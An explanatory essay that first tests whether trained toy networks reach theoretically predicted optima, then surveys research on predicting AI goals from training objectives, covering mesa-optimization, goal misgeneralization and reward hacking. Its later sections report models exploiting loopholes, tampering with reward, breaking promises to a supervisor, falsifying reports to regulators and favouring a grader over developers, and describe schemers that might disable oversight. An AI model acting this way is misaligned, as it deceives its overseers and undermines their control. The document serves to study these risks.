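Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found a mismatch caused by the training objective. Their network reads strings of n a's followed by n b's, one symbol at a time, and predicts the next symbol. They set the weights by hand so that one memory cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, which gives the right probabilities for every n. They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best of these handled strings up to n = 72 and failed at 73.

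The scores suggest that this is not a failure of training, although it looks like one. The table gives the lowest loss that Lan and colleagues found near each network. L1 and L2 are penalties on the absolute values and squares of the weights, here with a strength of 0.1. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the weights, plus the number needed to encode the data using the network.

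| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Prediction loss + L1 | 250 | 17 |
| Prediction loss + L2 | 37,200 | 42 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Without a penalty, the two networks tie on loss, and a network trained without early stopping reached a slightly lower loss of 0.357. Its accuracy on strings up to n = 1,500 was 65%, compared with 77% for the best trained network. More training lowered the loss but moved the network further from the perfect solution. The counter is optimal for the whole language, but the loss is computed on 950 sampled strings, and a network can also fit the accidental frequencies in that sample.

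The size of the L2 gap depends partly on how Lan and colleagues built the counter. The counter needs large weights to keep its memory from leaking, and they chose 127 because it is short to write in binary. The squared weights in the memory cell add up to 25 × 127², or about 403,000. With 10 in place of 127, the sum would be 2,500 and the penalty 250, still about six times the trained network's total. The counter would lose about 0.005% of its value at each step. So the ranking under L2 probably doesn't depend on the choice of 127.

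### Starting from the predicted solution

If the predicted solution is a minimum of the training loss, training that starts there should stay there. Abudy, Well and colleagues tested this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025). They started with hand-built or previously discovered networks that solve such language tasks almost perfectly, ran gradient descent for 1,000 passes through the data, and measured how far the loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

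| Task | At the start | After training, no penalty | After training, L1 | After training, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Matched brackets | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Abudy and colleagues conclude that the perfect solutions are not even local minima of the penalised objectives. The evidence is clearest for the brackets. Without a penalty, the networks drifted so little that they may only have adjusted to their training sample. Each result comes from a single seed.

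They also searched for networks with a low description length, using a genetic algorithm because this objective has no usable gradient. The search kept the perfect networks for the simplest tasks and replaced others with shorter ones. For two kinds of brackets, it replaced the hand-built network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits, and the total description length of network and training data fell from about 2,701 bits to 2,457. The hand-built network was therefore not the optimum of this objective either. The shorter network's test loss was 2% above the theoretical optimum.

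Bhagat and colleagues ran a version of this test by continuing training on clean labels, and the loss returned to the baseline. This ruled out the possibility that the mixing in the labels had only helped training find a solution that would have stayed good without it.

If a network starts at the predicted optimum and stays there during training, this shows only that the prediction is a local minimum. In deep classifiers with weak weight decay, gradient descent can remain at the collapsed simplex even though other arrangements have a lower loss. A test that starts from the prediction therefore also needs to compare the prediction's loss with that of other arrangements.

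### Stuck or unfinished

If the predicted solution has a lower loss than the trained network in the training code, the remaining question is whether more training would reach it. The loss sometimes identifies where a run has stopped. For the toy model with six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues calculated a loss of 0.0482 for the hexagon, 0.0618 for a pentagon whose sixth output is the best constant, and 0.0687 for a pentagon whose sixth output is always zero. A run that levels off at one of these values has probably reached the corresponding critical point. They followed 400 runs for 5,000 passes each, and none went from a pentagon to the hexagon.

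Running other seeds can establish that a better solution is reachable. Garrod and Keating show two runs of a ten-class classifier model with identical settings. One ended at the simplex and the other at antipodal pairs, which have a lower loss. The first run was therefore stuck, or at least had not reached the best solution available.

If every seed gives the same answer, the objective is a more likely cause of the mismatch than chance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how unevenly their networks spread the error over the 100 functions by dividing the standard deviation of the error by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five higher powers they tried, and it varied by at most 0.003 across ten seeds. Training can still get stuck at the same suboptimal solution from every starting point, so the scores are also needed to identify the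 cause.

Width is harder to interpret because it can change both the optimum and how training approaches it. An extra neuron helped small ReLU networks copy a target, although the best possible loss was zero with or without it. In deep classifiers, extra width made the worse solution more common.

### When the losses agree

Two networks with the same loss may differ in ways that don't matter, or may compute the answer differently. Replacing part of the trained network with its predicted form can help to tell which, but the result needs careful interpretation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim predicted that their network's output weights would roughly invert its input weights. When they replaced the trained output weights with an exact, rescaled inverse, the loss rose by 15%. When they trained a new network with this constraint from the start, the loss was only 5% higher than without it.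 Most of the 15% increase arose because the two sets of weights had adapted to each other.

Many assignments of neurons to functions do equally well. For example, the best hand-designed code matched the trained one. But random assignments whose sets of neurons overlapped more had up to 1.9 times the trained network's loss. A theory of this network should therefore predict how much the sets overlap rather than which neurons are assigned to each function.

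### One mismatch, step by step

Elhage and colleagues' model with two features and one hidden dimension is small enough that we can apply the tests by calculation. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active 10% of the time (p = 0.1). Theory predicts an antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1, but a training run ends with weights 1 and 0, so the network does not represent feature 2.

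1. Score both solutions. The pair has a loss of 0.0033 and the trained network about 0.031, nearly ten times as much. The run is not optimal, and the two solutions are not equally good. If the code also applies weight decay, both need rescoring, because the pair has twice as much squared weight.
2. Start training at the pair. It should change the weights by less than 1% and then stop. The pair is therefore very close to a minimum, and the question is why training did not leave the other solution.
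3. Check the bias on the ignored output. If it is 0.05, the feature's average value, the loss is 0.0308. If it is negative, the output is always zero and the loss is 0.0333.

The bias determines whether the run is stuck. With a bias of 0.05, changing the ignored weight from 0 to a small negative value −ε changes the loss by

(5p²/6 − p/3) ε² = −0.025 ε²

The loss falls, so the solution is a saddle and longer training should help. The loss falls slowly at first. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight takes about 7,000 steps to go from −0.001 to −0.05, so a run that ended during this time stopped too early.

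With a negative bias, a small change to the weight leaves the second output at zero and only adds interference to the first. No small change lowers the loss, so this solution is a local minimum. The loss along a straight line from each ignored solution to the pair shows the difference.

| Share of the way to the pair | Bias starts at 0.05 | Bias starts at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0308 | 0.0333 |
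| 25% | 0.0279 | 0.0335 |
| 50% | 0.0194 | 0.0242 |
| 75% | 0.0090 | 0.0105 |
| 100% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

The hill in the last column is only 0.0002 high, but full-batch gradient descent with small steps can't cross it. The calculation above shows that every route has a hill in this case, which the straight line alone can't prove because it is only one possible route.

To confirm the diagnosis, we could set the bias to 0.05 by hand and continue training. The loss should drop immediately to 0.0308 and later to 0.0033. We could then repeat the run from many seeds to see how often this happens. It may be common, since ignored features in the much larger networks of Guo and colleagues typically ended with negative biases.

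### Revising the model

Once the tests have identified a cause, a researcher may want to add a constraint to the theory. As with a term added to the objective, either the constraint needs evidence other than the mismatch it explains, or the revised theory must correctly predict something nobody has yet measured. Research on dung flies met the first condition when researchers used microscopy, without relying on copulation times, to find out how sperm displacement works.

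The theory of low-rank bias in deep classifiers implies that strengthening weight decay, which is in the training code, should lower the rank, and Súkeník and colleagues observed this. They also found lower ranks with higher learning rates. The learning rate is not part of the loss, so the optimum can't explain this effect, and they attribute the collapse that does occur to a bias of the optimisation procedure.

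The conjecture that shared embeddings limit a transformer to a few frequencies has not been tested in isolation, because the networks that use many more frequencies lack attention as well as embeddings. The conjecture does lead to a new prediction. If we add a shared embedding matrix to a network with one hidden layer and change nothing else, the network should use fewer frequencies, and fewer still with stronger weight decay.

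Researchers should sometimes run the tests even when prediction and network agree, because they will miss some errors if they check only mismatches. The trained phase diagram for two features resembled the theoretical one even though the list of candidate solutions left out better ones.

### The mismatches sorted by cause

"Settled" in the table means a calculation or a direct test supports the cause. "Probable" means the evidence fits the cause but doesn't rule out another.

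| Cause | Prediction | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Two often-active features, no bias: drop one or oppose them | The exact optimum stores their sum | Settled |
| Derivation | Minimum loss for 10,000 features | Trained networks went slightly below it | Settled: the formula is approximate |
| Derivation | Deep classifiers form a simplex | Some found low-rank solutions with a lower loss | Settled |
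| Objective | 50 neurons compute at most 50 functions | The loss was lower than this allows | Settled: the labels contained an extra term |
| Objective | Features form a pentagon | With few examples, the examples formed a polygon | Settled |
| Objective | Counting network for a's and b's | Trained networks failed on long strings | Probable |
| Objective | Transformers memorise their training tasks | With many tasks, they used a general method | Undecided: the proposed complexity cost is not in the code |
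| Stuck | ReLU network copies a target of 20 neurons | 94% of runs ended in a bad minimum | Settled |
| Stuck | Six features form a hexagon | Runs stayed at a pentagon | Settled |
| Stuck | Deep classifiers have low rank | Wide ones often formed a simplex | Probable |
| Stuck | Neurons in a permutation network share one vector | In some networks it varied, and the loss was higher | Probable |
| Stopped early | Each hidden unit holds one principal component | This took very long training | Settled |
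| Equally good | Weights with a fractal pattern | Random-looking weights had nearly the same loss | Settled |
| Mechanism | Permutation networks multiply matrices | The scores fit, but the neurons can work without multiplying | Probable |
| Unknown | Modular addition uses all 56 frequencies | A transformer used five | Undecided |
| Unknown | Permutation networks use every representation | Most learned two | Undecided: fewer neurons and a different penalty |
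| Unknown | Cosine-shaped input weights | Some ReLU networks learned square waves | Undecided: the ReLU optimum is unknown |

In the last three rows, the theorem and the experiment concern different networks, so the mismatch isn't yet evidence against either. For the transformer, the first step would be to construct a solution spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, using the transformer's own embeddings, attention and neurons, and compute its loss with the weight decay used in training. If this loss is higher than the trained network's, the evenly spread solution is not optimal for the transformer. If it is lower, training missed a better solution, and a run started from the constructed weights would show whether gradient descent can stay there.

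## Can a model's goals be predicted from its training objective?

Some people argue that if training finds the optimum in small tasks, enough training should give a powerful AI system whatever goal scores best on its objective. The argument mostly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a person or program gives a system's actions a score, called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system's goal might become the result that its trainers reward, such as a clean room, or it might become the reward itself, in which case the system would clean the room only while cleaning is rewarded.

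The argument is strongest for wanting the reward itself. Working out what the grader rewards and then doing it succeeds in every environment, while many other habits earn a high reward in one environment but fail in another. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) expect that more reinforcement learning will make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. The toy networks seem to support this expectation, since gradient descent repeatedly found optimal structures that nobody had built in.

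### How good is the toy record?

The strength of that support depends on how exact the predictions were, whether ordinary runs matched them, and whether researchers made them before seeing the result.

| Prediction | How exact | Which runs matched | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear autoencoder with weight decay stores the principal directions | Exact sizes | The networks shown, for many penalty strengths | An experiment |
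| A ReLU network copies a target of 20 neurons | Exact, with zero loss | 6% of 1,000 runs | The optimum, known by construction |
| Two features share a dimension if they are rare enough | Regions matched, borders only roughly | The average of the best nine runs in ten | Derivation and test in one paper |
| Features in a plane form a polygon | Exact losses for regular polygons | The best of several runs for the pentagon; none of 400 runs went from a pentagon to the better hexagon | The observed pentagon |
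| A classifier's classes form a simplex | Exact angles | Typical runs, across 480 networks | The observation |
| Deep classifiers use fewer directions than a simplex | Exact solution in a few runs | All ten runs of one model had a lower loss than the simplex | Derivation and test in one paper |
| Neurons that add modulo p use one frequency each, and the network uses them all | Exact, including the margin | A network of the theorem's kind; a transformer used 5 of 56 frequencies | The observed frequencies |
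| Neurons in a permutation network use one representation each, and the network uses them all | Exact, including the margin | A network of the theorem's kind; most of 50 ordinary runs learned two representations | The observed representations |
| With a fourth-power loss, 50 neurons compute 100 functions | Only that the error spreads over all the functions | All ten seeds | The prediction |
| How many features a network of width 400 can recover at once | 10.79 predicted, 10.51 measured | One run | The prediction |

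In half of the rows, researchers saw the structure first and then found an objective whose optimum has it. Such a derivation can still be correct, and the margin theorem also gave a number that nobody had measured. But the researchers knew what answer they were looking for, and we don't know how many attempts to derive a known structure failed and went unpublished. Researchers recorded only one number before training, in the last row, and they got it by extrapolating rather than by deriving an optimum.

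A prediction of a large AI system's goals has to be made in advance. It also has to hold for a single training run, because nobody can train such a system from 1,000 seeds and keep the best result.

### Goals that score the same in training

Predicting a model's goals from its weights is a separate problem. In the toy tasks, the objective is known and the data usually include every input or an unlimited supply of new ones, so equally good solutions mostly differ in ways that don't affect the output. But two different goals can lead to the same reward on every training example and to different actions on new ones.

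*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) centres on this question. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and a network it trains might be one too. The paper calls the training objective the base objective and the network's own objective, if it has one, the mesa-objective. Training selects weights by the behaviour they produce, so it affects the mesa-objective only indirectly.

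In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same reward, and they behave differently only when a maze has a blue door and a red object that is not a door. The number of goals that earn the same reward grows quickly as the doors share more properties. If the door is always red, on the north wall and next to a lamp, the agent could be looking for any one or more of four properties (door, red, north wall, lamp), which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 rules with identical rewards.

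If training included one more kind of maze, with a blue door on the south wall and far from any lamp, only the rule "go to the door" would work in every maze. Trainers can add such mazes if they know which properties to vary, but in a complicated environment they may not notice that two properties always occur together.

Sometimes the training data show which goal the reward depends on, but training still can't select for that goal. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, the data show that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp to be on both press the button as often as they can, so selection by behaviour can't distinguish them.

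Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favour the wrong goal. A proxy can take less computation to pursue than the real objective. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but a child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, without calculating the effect on its chances of reproducing. Proxies can also be simpler to represent, and there are more of them. Because there are more of them, the paper concludes that when many objectives fit the training data equally well, most of the successful optimizers that training could produce will have the wrong one.

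The number of solutions that fit the training data is a weak guide to which one training finds. Nanda and colleagues' addition network never saw about 8,900 of the possible pairs during training. Each unseen pair has 113 possible answers, so 113 to the power of about 8,900 ways of answering them fit the training data perfectly, and only one is right. Strong weight decay helped the network learn the right one. The training process's bias towards some solutions can therefore outweigh an enormous number of alternatives, but nothing guarantees that this bias leads to the goal the trainers intended.

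### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the idea that trained systems will be "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the policy-gradient methods he discusses, a common kind of reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes the network by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action.

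In his example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that recognise trash and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It has no reason to seize the button, because nothing in its training has made the button attractive. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing the button would change what the robot cares about.

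Turner also answers the objection that training selects for high reward. When an agent gets a reward only by reaching a goal, training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who mostly pursue other things, so an agent selected for X doesn't necessarily want X. This argument removes a reason to expect reward optimizers, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely.

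The convergence theorems of reinforcement learning guarantee the best policy for a reward function under certain conditions. He replies that if real learning met those conditions, the value of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would spread back through an agent's estimates until the agent travelled there to take the drug. Real agents don't try everything, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. By contrast, Morwani and colleagues trained their networks on every pair of numbers, leaving no input unexplored.

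Turner notes some limits to his argument. He says that the choice of algorithm might matter, that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward because they help in every task, and that starting from a language model changes the initial computations in ways he had not analysed. The last limit has become important because, as *Demand characteristics* points out, language models begin reinforcement learning with knowledge of reward models and alignment tests from the text they have read. They can reason about the grader from the start, and training can amplify this habit whenever it happens to earn a high reward, so on this account a model can take an interest in the grader without having a hidden goal.

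### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this question uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, agents missed it and carried on to the end of the level. Agents did this less often when the coin had been randomly placed in more of their training levels.

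*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The algorithm matters as well as the data. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the right end, then continued to learn on new levels without any information about reward, and learned to go for the coin. Agents without this further training had received the same information about reward but behaved differently, so the reward alone can't have determined what the agents pursued.

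These experiments measure behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against inferring too much from it. They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to serve and which even a bottle cap has. An agent that always runs right might be searching for a route to the wall, or it might only have a habit of moving right. Blocking the usual route would show the difference, because only an agent that plans would look for another.

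### Models trained where cheating pays

Work on language models has tested a more direct prediction, that a model will cheat if cheating scores best. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four environments without being told to. The loopholes included a flawed measure of success and a chance to tamper with the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits small grid-based test environments with language-model agents and finds that reinforcement learning doesn't correct such failures. It describes them as a structural consequence of optimising an imperfect measure with a capable model. In these studies the objective predicts behaviour fairly well, at least in environments like those used in training.

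The models' behaviour elsewhere is harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on open cheating increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They also report that *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, can partly prevent this even though the reward for cheating stays the same.

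Højmark and colleagues then measured whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because models often recognise such a setup as a test. One model decided to follow the user on the grounds that graders would reward that. So they changed what the models believed:

1. Pick a harmless choice in computer code, such as single or double quotation marks.
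2. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one option and OpenAI's leadership prefers the other.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each option appears.

If a model follows its grader, the two copies make opposite choices in the grader's favour, and those choices are reversed if it follows the leadership.

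The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. In most cases it identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original model had already leaned that way. The method also detected when models had been deliberately trained to cheat. After such training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports that this difference matches how strongly the two models had taken up cheating.

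They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over the users, the leadership or a fictional European law grew during training. Preferences changed little in comparisons that left out the grader. The preference for the grader clearly grew on two of the four main tests, while results on the other two were mixed.

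One experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

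This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend more on beliefs about the grader, and it counts against a broad reading of Turner's argument. It doesn't show a reward optimizer by his definition, because no model had to choose between completing a task and getting the reward. Højmark and colleagues' definition also doesn't separate a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The results cover only coding tasks and a few checkpoints of one training run.

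### Predicting motives from what training selects

Many motives earn the same reward, so some researchers have tried to work out which of them training would select. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*. It starts from a causal diagram that runs from an AI's actions, through reward, to the influence a pattern of thinking keeps after training. They use it to ask which patterns lead to actions that preserve those patterns.

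Mallen's follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of model that training might produce. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward or continued influence for its own sake. A *schemer* wants influence as a means to some long-term goal. A *kludge* has a collection of narrower aims that happen to fit the training tasks, such as writing in the expected test answers or flattering the user. At their best, all three behave the same way in training. After training, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge probably couldn't carry out such an unfamiliar plan.

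The model therefore predicts behaviour in training but not the motive behind it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, also by Mallen, says that the outcome depends on "implicit priors", the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that are equally successful. It suggests, for example, that a schemer needs some extra computation to check whether playing along still serves its long-term goal. Training never uses this check, so the check might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. This resembles the argument that weight decay removes whatever a network doesn't need, but no one has measured how large the effect is for motives.

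Small details of the objective can separate two motives. In basic policy-gradient training, the update for an action depends on its return, which adds up the current and later rewards but counts later ones for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and an agent can take a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. Taking 1 now has a return of 1, and waiting has a return of 0.75, so training favours taking the smaller reward now. An agent that wanted the highest total reward would wait. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of a task, and in that case, as *Fitness-Seekers* points out, seeking what training favours and seeking the highest total reward lead to the same actions.

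### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* asks when training would favour reasoning about reward over ordinary skill. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about how to get reward, r the average reward of those attempts, and l the average reward of the others. The expected reward is then

p · r + (1 − p) · l

Training raises p when r is greater than l. It also improves both skills, and each improves faster when the model uses it more often.

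Suppose that p starts at 1%, that attempts based on reward-seeking succeed 60% of the time and ordinary attempts 20% of the time, and that gradient ascent on this formula can change p, r and l equally easily. With one environment, almost all the practice goes to ordinary skill, which catches up with reward-seeking while p is still about 1%. With 100 environments, if everything learned about reward-seeking carries over between them and none of the ordinary skill does, reward-seeking takes over most attempts before ordinary skill reaches 30%.

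*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety can make up for a very low starting share of reward-seeking attempts. This is a precise version of the best case for predicting a model's goals from its training objective. It depends on the starting share, the initial advantage and the amount of transfer, none of which is part of the reward. The post describes its assumptions as unrealistic. For instance, it treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it doesn't let ordinary skill help attempts that reason about reward. It proposes experiments but has not yet tested the model on real training runs.

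*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* reaches the related conclusion that the strategies a model tries early can determine which solution it learns, because early success makes a strategy more common. The frequencies in He and colleagues' addition networks grew in much the same way. The researchers could read each frequency's starting strength from the weights, but nobody has a comparable measure of a language model's motives before reinforcement learning.

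In a follow-up post, Mallen adds that reflection and deliberation, which the model leaves out, may influence motives more than selection does. He also expects motives to change after training, as human cultures do, once AI systems can remember and communicate better.

### Telling the motives apart

If the training objective doesn't determine a model's motives, researchers need situations in which different motives lead to different actions. Ordinary alignment tests may not provide them. *From personas to intentions* warns that training can improve a model's scores on such tests without changing its underlying motives. Højmark and colleagues' method is one way to tell motives apart, because it puts the grader and the developer in conflict.

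*Fitness-Seekers* describes another, the "honest test", in which developers would offer a model real control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants reward now should accept, even if it understands that the developers might then decide not to release it. A schemer would have a reason to decline. But a model may not believe the offer, since it can't check that the developers won't interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Training models against the results would make this worse, because a reward-seeker could learn to disbelieve the offer.
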